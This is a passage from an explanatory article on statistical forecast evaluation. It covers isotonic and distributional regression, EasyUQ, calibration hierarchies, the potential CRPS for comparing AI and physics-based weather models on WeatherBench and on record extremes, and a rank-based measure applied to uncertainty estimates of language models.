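The raw ensemble did worse than always forecasting the average rain frequency, which would have scored 0.244. When between 21 and 42 of its 52 members predicted rain, it rained about 48% of the time, whatever the exact number. EMOS removed most of the miscalibration but lost some discrimination. The logistic model, which used past data and no weather model, was about as well calibrated as EMOS and much better at separating wet days from dry ones, a difference that a reliability check alone would not have shown.

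With so few days, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will show some miscalibration by chance. In the five-day example, three of the recalibrated forecasts are certainties, which five days of data cannot justify. Gneiting and his coauthors therefore add bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. The bands assume that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which is doubtful for consecutive days of weather. In simulations, CORP estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning at every sample size, except when those frequencies hardly varied with the forecast.

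According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), isotonic regression is now widely used for such splits. People also use it to correct future forecasts. Whether this reliably reduces calibration error was an open problem until *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proved that, for yes-or-no events, the error shrinks toward zero as the amount of data n grows. The proven rate is slow, at n^(−1/6) apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving the error takes about 64 times as much data.

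### From a single number to a distribution

*Isotonic Distributional Regression* (Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2019; journal version 2021) extended the approach from yes-or-no events to quantities such as temperature or rainfall. The method uses past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, and assumes that the probability of exceeding any given threshold never falls as the forecast rises. Exceeding a threshold is a yes-or-no event, so isotonic regression can estimate the probability that the outcome is at or below each threshold. Together, these probabilities form a complete distribution.

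Suppose a model forecast 10, 12 and 14 degrees on three days, and the actual temperatures were 11, 15 and 13. The last two temperatures are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. A forecast of 10 then gives a 100% chance of 11 degrees, while a forecast of 12 or 14 gives a 50% chance of 13 and a 50% chance of 15. Three days are far too few, but with thousands of days the steps become small and the distributions realistic.

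The authors proved that exactly one set of distributions minimizes the mean CRPS on the training data among all those that respect the ordering. The same set is also optimal under a broad class of other proper scoring rules, including essentially every rule that depends only on the probability of passing a threshold or only on a quantile. Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger had shown in 2016 that such rules are weighted sums of simple ones. The isotonic solution is best under each simple rule, and therefore under any weighted sum of them. The theorem does not cover the logarithmic score, because that score needs smooth densities and the method gives probability only to values that occurred in the training data.

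Optimality on past data does not guarantee good forecasts. Henzi and colleagues proved that the estimates for new cases converge to the true distributions as the data grow, if the ordering assumption holds and the true distributions change smoothly with the forecast. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) showed that, with one predictor, the expected error, measured by the CRPS, shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). In a test on ECMWF rain forecasts, the method was competitive with Bayesian model averaging, EMOS and a third technique, all in versions built for rain. It needed no tuning beyond choosing how to order the ensemble forecasts.

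When the only input is one number, the user has no choices to make. Walz, Henzi and colleagues developed this case in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022, final version 2024). EasyUQ turns single-valued output from any model into probability distributions, without access to the model's inputs. Walz and colleagues trained it on 5,114 pairs of three-day temperature forecasts and outcomes from 2010 to 2016, for a point over Poland. They then produced distributions for February 2017 from ECMWF's single high-resolution run, with a small fraction of the computation an ensemble needs. Only the rank order of the forecasts matters, so a constant warm bias of 3 degrees would not change the distributions. *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024) calls EasyUQ an attractive benchmark because it runs automatically. EasyUQ is also the basis of the potential CRPS, a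 later measure for comparing weather models.

The ordering assumption can fail. Suppose temperatures are normally distributed around the forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 degree when the forecast is 10 degrees and 3 degrees when it is 11. The chance of less than 5 degrees is then practically zero after the lower forecast and about 2% after the higher one, so the order is reversed in the cold tail. Any two normal distributions with different variances break the assumption somewhere. Walz and colleagues reply that spreads usually vary only mildly, so violations stay small and far out in the tails. They also cite a proof that, when a model's output takes only a limited set of values, imposing the order improves the estimates even if it is slightly wrong. This defense works well for everyday weather but less well for extremes, where the tails matter most. Basic EasyUQ also gives no probability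 to temperatures beyond the training record. A smoothed version, which spreads each distribution into a continuous density, eases this problem.

Ziegel has since worked on guarantees that do not need the ordering assumption. Her keynote *Calibration of probabilistic predictions* (Ziegel, 2026) described refitting the isotonic method with every possible value of the next outcome. This gives a band of distributions instead of a single one, and the band always contains a calibrated distribution, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable. A band is less precise than a single distribution, and her bound on its average width, 14n^(−1/6), falls below 1, the greatest possible width, only with more than 7.5 million cases. The bands may be much narrower in practice. She and her colleagues have tried the method on temperatures and on how long patients stay in Swiss intensive care units.

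### The strictest notion of calibration

The 2007 work showed that forecasts can have a flat PIT histogram and still be wrong. Resin, Lu Yang (a statistician at the University of Minnesota) and Gneiting sorted the many definitions of calibration by strength in *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026). Gneiting devoted the second of his Wald Lectures to this work.

Auto-calibration, the strongest notion in their hierarchy, requires that, among all occasions with the same forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For rain or no rain, the forecast is a single probability, so an analyst can collect the days with a forecast near 80% and count how often it rained. A temperature forecast is a whole curve, and the same curve may never occur twice. Analysts then have no group of days to count and have to use weaker notions, which involve one feature of the curve at a time.

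A flat PIT histogram is one of these. Another is marginal calibration, which requires the average of all the forecast distributions to match the long-run distribution of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster from the 2007 simulation failed this condition, although its PIT histogram was flat. But marginal calibration misses other faults. For example, an ensemble may have ten members drawn from the true distribution on days when the chance of rain is 50%. On some days seven members will show rain by luck, and the forecast will be 70% although the chance is still 50%. Such errors cancel out on average, so the ensemble is marginally calibrated but not auto-calibrated.

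Forecasts can pass many calibration checks and still give the wrong probabilities. Resin and colleagues constructed six forecasts for an outcome of 1, 2 or 3 that together pass the PIT check, marginal calibration and stricter checks of every threshold and quantile. Yet one of the six gives the outcomes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% when the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. A newer check, which Yang had designed for counts and Resin and colleagues extended to other outcomes, detects the error.

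For outcomes without a natural order, such as the species of an animal in a photograph, people in machine learning often use confidence calibration. It compares the probability a forecaster gives to the class they think most likely with how often that class is correct. The paper gives a three-class example in which the forecast probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the true ones are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The forecaster names the first class with 40% confidence and is right 40% of the time, so the forecast has perfect confidence calibration even though the second class is actually the most likely.

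The authors introduced modal calibration to catch this error. It requires that whenever a forecaster names a class as most likely, that class is the most common outcome. It misses the opposite error, because a forecaster who is always certain of a class that occurs 60% of the time still passes. The authors suggest checking modal, confidence and marginal calibration together, which takes far less work than a separate reliability diagram for every class. They expect this to be enough for most applications, but nobody has yet tried it in practice.

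## Comparing AI weather models and testing language models

### The potential CRPS

Physics-based weather models calculate how the atmosphere will move, while AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. When AI models began to rival physics-based ones, around 2022, researchers disagreed about how to compare the two fairly. Developers often train an AI model to minimize its squared error, then use squared error to compare it with a physics-based model that wasn't trained to minimize it.

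Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 20 meters per second, or miss it, leaving winds of 4. An AI model trained to minimize squared error forecasts the average, 12, so its squared error is 64 whether or not the storm hits. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the storm, so it forecasts either 20 or 4. If it is right half the time, its squared error averages 128. The AI model's average squared error is half as large, although neither model can predict whether the storm will hit.

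Gneiting argued in 2011 that forecasters should know the error measure in advance. Disclosing the measure doesn't settle this dispute, because developers can retrain an AI model for the chosen measure but can't adapt a physics-based model in the same way. Many comparisons also used the physics-based model's raw output, although weather services postprocess it before publishing a forecast.

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, proposed a measure called the potential CRPS, or PC. (The abbreviations stand for AI and numerical weather prediction.) It has two steps:

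1. For each model, fit EasyUQ to the forecasts and outcomes of the evaluation period.
2. Compute the mean CRPS of the resulting distributions.

In the earlier three-day example, with forecasts of 10, 12 and 14 degrees and outcomes of 11, 15 and 13, the CRPS after EasyUQ is 0 on the first day and 0.5 on each of the others, so PC is 0.33 degrees. Forecasts of 20, 22 and 40 would have the same PC, because they are in the same order. PC is zero if the outcome is a non-decreasing function of the forecast. Its upper limit, here 0.89 degrees, is the score for ignoring the forecasts and giving the three observed temperatures equal chances each day.

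Fitting a method to the data used to judge it is normally unfair. It is acceptable here because every model's output is treated the same way, and PC measures how much information the output contains, not how accurate it is as it stands.

The authors demonstrated this with 10,000 simulated cases, in which a weather state between 0 and 10 determines the distribution of the outcome. They compared four series of forecasts: the state itself, and the mean, median and 90% quantile of the outcome given that state. All four carry the same information, because each can be calculated from any other.

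| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss (90%) | PC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

The mean, the median and the quantile each had the lowest error under the measure that suits them. When the same series served as predictions of the square of the outcome, the 90% quantile had the lowest error under all three measures, simply because its values tended to be larger. PC was again the same for all four.

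### Results on WeatherBench

The group applied PC to two public benchmarks. WeatherBench 1, from 2020, tested three-day forecasts of the temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometers. The physics-based models clearly beat a neural network and a linear regression, both under PC and under the usual measures.

WeatherBench 2, released in 2024, included forecasts for 2020 from much better AI models. Gneiting and his coauthors compared ECMWF's high-resolution model, HRES, with two of these AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. All three started from the same ECMWF analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. GraphCast had a lower PC than HRES for surface pressure, temperature and wind speed at every lead time from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather generally did better than HRES on pressure and wind speed but worse on temperature.

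The result for temperature is less certain than the other two. WeatherBench 2 also has versions of the AI models that start from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that draws on observations made hours after the moment it describes. When the group compared these versions with HRES, the ranking for pressure and wind generally stayed the same, whether they used ERA5 or the ECMWF analysis as the truth. For temperature, the ranking depended on that choice, and at very many of the 29,040 grid points the difference from HRES was not statistically significant. The group concluded that the different starting conditions hid the differences between the models.

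PC also came close to the CRPS of a real ensemble. It could have been too low, because EasyUQ is fitted to the observed outcomes, or too high, because an ensemble has more information than a single run. At individual grid points, the PC of HRES correlated almost perfectly with the CRPS of ECMWF's operational ensemble, though it was slightly too low one day ahead and too high at seven and ten days. Brenowitz and colleagues had earlier built substitute ensembles from forecasts that one model issued at successive times. Gneiting and colleagues found that this method was much too optimistic, arguably because some of those forecasts had shorter lead times.

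They also stated the limits of their measure. PC evaluates one variable at one place and one lead time, so it can't detect physically inconsistent winds and pressures in a forecast. It needs at least a few hundred cases, and beyond a few thousand it becomes difficult to compute. It also doesn't penalize consistent bias, so it is a poor guide for anyone who plans to use the raw output. They still prefer to name the error measure in advance wherever that treats the competitors equally.

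### Record-breaking weather

A model that forecasts well on average can still fail in a heat wave. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that the physics-based model HRES beat the AI models when temperatures or winds broke records. Their coauthor Sebastian Engelke said in a KIT press release that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

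Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) extended PC to such events in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* and came to a different conclusion. They fitted EasyUQ as before but scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. In forecasts for 2020, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, lead time and type of monthly record they considered. Gneiting is not an author, but they thank him for discussions.

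Zhongwei Zhang, the lead author of the paper that favored HRES, then worked with Biegert's group on a study that helps explain the conflict. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, applied several measures to the same forecasts for 2022. They also counted how often each model forecast a record. For heat over land, the counts were as follows:

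| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Records forecast per actual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When only the occasions on which a record was broken are counted, as in Zhang's earlier paper, false alarms are not penalized and HRES generally scores best, which is another example of the forecaster's dilemma. The group also tried a weighted squared error that can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Under that measure, HRES did worst at longer lead times. Under the extended PC, it did best at short lead times but had no consistent advantage at longer ones. All the models' forecasts contained roughly the same information about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly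 in calibration. Someone who fears a missed heat wave far more than a false alarm could therefore reasonably prefer the raw output of HRES.

Much of this difficulty comes from comparing single-number forecasts. Gneiting and his coauthors on the PC paper expected less trouble with probabilistic AI models, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, whichever one the developers used in training. Two studies from October 2026, neither by Gneiting, tested such models on records.

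Wessel and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted record-breaking heat three days ahead. Two AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, improved the Brier score by 24% and 21% relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble, while EMOS improved it by 14%. The result depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases and ECMWF's own analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models were clearly better when judged against ECMWF's analysis, while the results against ERA5 were mixed. The AI models also did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 10% and 7% at three days, so their lead is unlikely to be only an artifact of ECMWF's analysis.

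In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan introduced in 2011. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. As the threshold moved further beyond the old record, their advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. The evidence now favors probabilistic AI models for record temperatures, though both studies cover a single year.

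### The coefficient of monotone association

In his first Wald lecture, Gneiting presented a measure that uses only the order of the forecasts and the order of the outcomes. Walz, Eberl and Gneiting call it the coefficient of monotone association (CMA) in *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2026, first released in 2025). It joins two measures that different fields have used separately.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers use the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the event happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting half. For continuous outcomes, they often use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces all values by their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation. The new measure is

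CMA(X, Y) = ½ [1 + cov(rank X, rank Y) / var(rank Y)]

where X is the forecast, Y is the outcome and tied values share their average rank. It runs from 0 to 1, and forecasts unrelated to the outcome get ½.

If forecasts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 precede two dry days and then two wet ones, they separate dry from wet perfectly, but the rank correlation is only 0.89 because the outcomes have ties and the forecasts don't. CMA divides by the variance of the outcome's ranks alone, and gives 1. If the days were dry, wet, dry and wet instead, CMA would be 0.75. This is also the AUC, since the forecasts put three of the four dry-wet pairs in the right order.

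When the outcome and forecast are both continuous, CMA equals (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is Spearman's correlation. For any continuous outcome, CMA is also a weighted average of the AUC values at every possible threshold, with the most weight at the median. Researchers who split a continuous outcome into "high" and "low" to use AUC can therefore use CMA instead, without picking a cutoff.

Rainfall suits the measure well because many days have exactly zero and a few have very large amounts. Walz and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 24-hour precipitation one day ahead, again using WeatherBench 2. GraphCast did better near the equator and HRES did better toward the poles. One possible reason is that developers give the polar regions less weight in training because they cover less area. Another is that developers of physics-based models mostly lived at middle latitudes and may have neglected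 the tropics. The result for the poles calls for some caution because the comparison treated ERA5 as the truth, and ERA5's precipitation data can be poor there.

### Uncertainty measures for language models

The same paper applies CMA to language models, which often give wrong answers in a confident tone. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure how uncertain a model is about an answer. A useful measure should assign lower uncertainty to better answers, and CMA can test this without a cutoff for how good an answer must be to count as correct.

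Walz, Eberl and Gneiting took their data and design from a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. They combined five uncertainty measures, four scores for answer quality, three language models (Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-7b-chat and GPT-3.5) and three question sets, for a total of 180 combinations. Two of the sets, NQ-open with 3,600 questions and TriviaQA with 11,322, have no accompanying text. The third, SQuAD, has 10,570 questions that test reading comprehension.

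The table gives CMA for three of the measures. The first is based on how similar several answers to the same question are, the second on the probability the model assigned to its answer, and the third, semantic entropy, on how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The quality score is ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer.

| Model and questions | Similarity of answers | Probability of answer | Semantic entropy |
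|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.672 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, TriviaQA | 0.765 | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.780 | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| Llama-2-7b, SQuAD | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.455 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, SQuAD | 0.423 | 0.559 | 0.513 |
| GPT-3.5, SQuAD | 0.578 | 0.650 | 0.640 |

All 120 combinations with NQ-open or TriviaQA had a CMA above ½. On SQuAD, 23 of 60 fell below ½, all with the two Llama models. In those cases, answers rated as more uncertain tended to be better. The authors suggest that reading comprehension adds uncertainty about the exact wording, but they did not test this. They found the results fairly robust to the choice of quality score, but SQuAD is an exception. For Llama-2-7b on SQuAD, one uncertainty measure had a CMA of 0.626 under a score based on the language model BERT and 0.458 under another score, METEOR.

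No uncertainty measure was best throughout. Every CMA above ½ was statistically significant at the 1% level, but with thousands of questions, even a value of 0.504 was significant, though it is useless in practice. All three language models are also years behind current ones, so the study is better evidence for the method than for how well uncertainty measures work today.

Huang and colleagues had designed their own measure, the rank calibration error, to check whether answer quality rises steadily as uncertainty falls. It was only loosely related to CMA in these data. Gneiting and his coauthors argue that CMA is easier to interpret, because a value of ½ always corresponds to random ratings.

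Gneiting's public statements about AI concern forecasts and how to evaluate them. In the PC paper, he and his coauthors called the recent progress of AI weather models "revolutionary". In the CMA paper, they speculated that physics-based and AI models would forecast precipitation about equally well worldwide if developers of each worked on the regions where their models are weak. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about AI risk or when more advanced AI might arrive.
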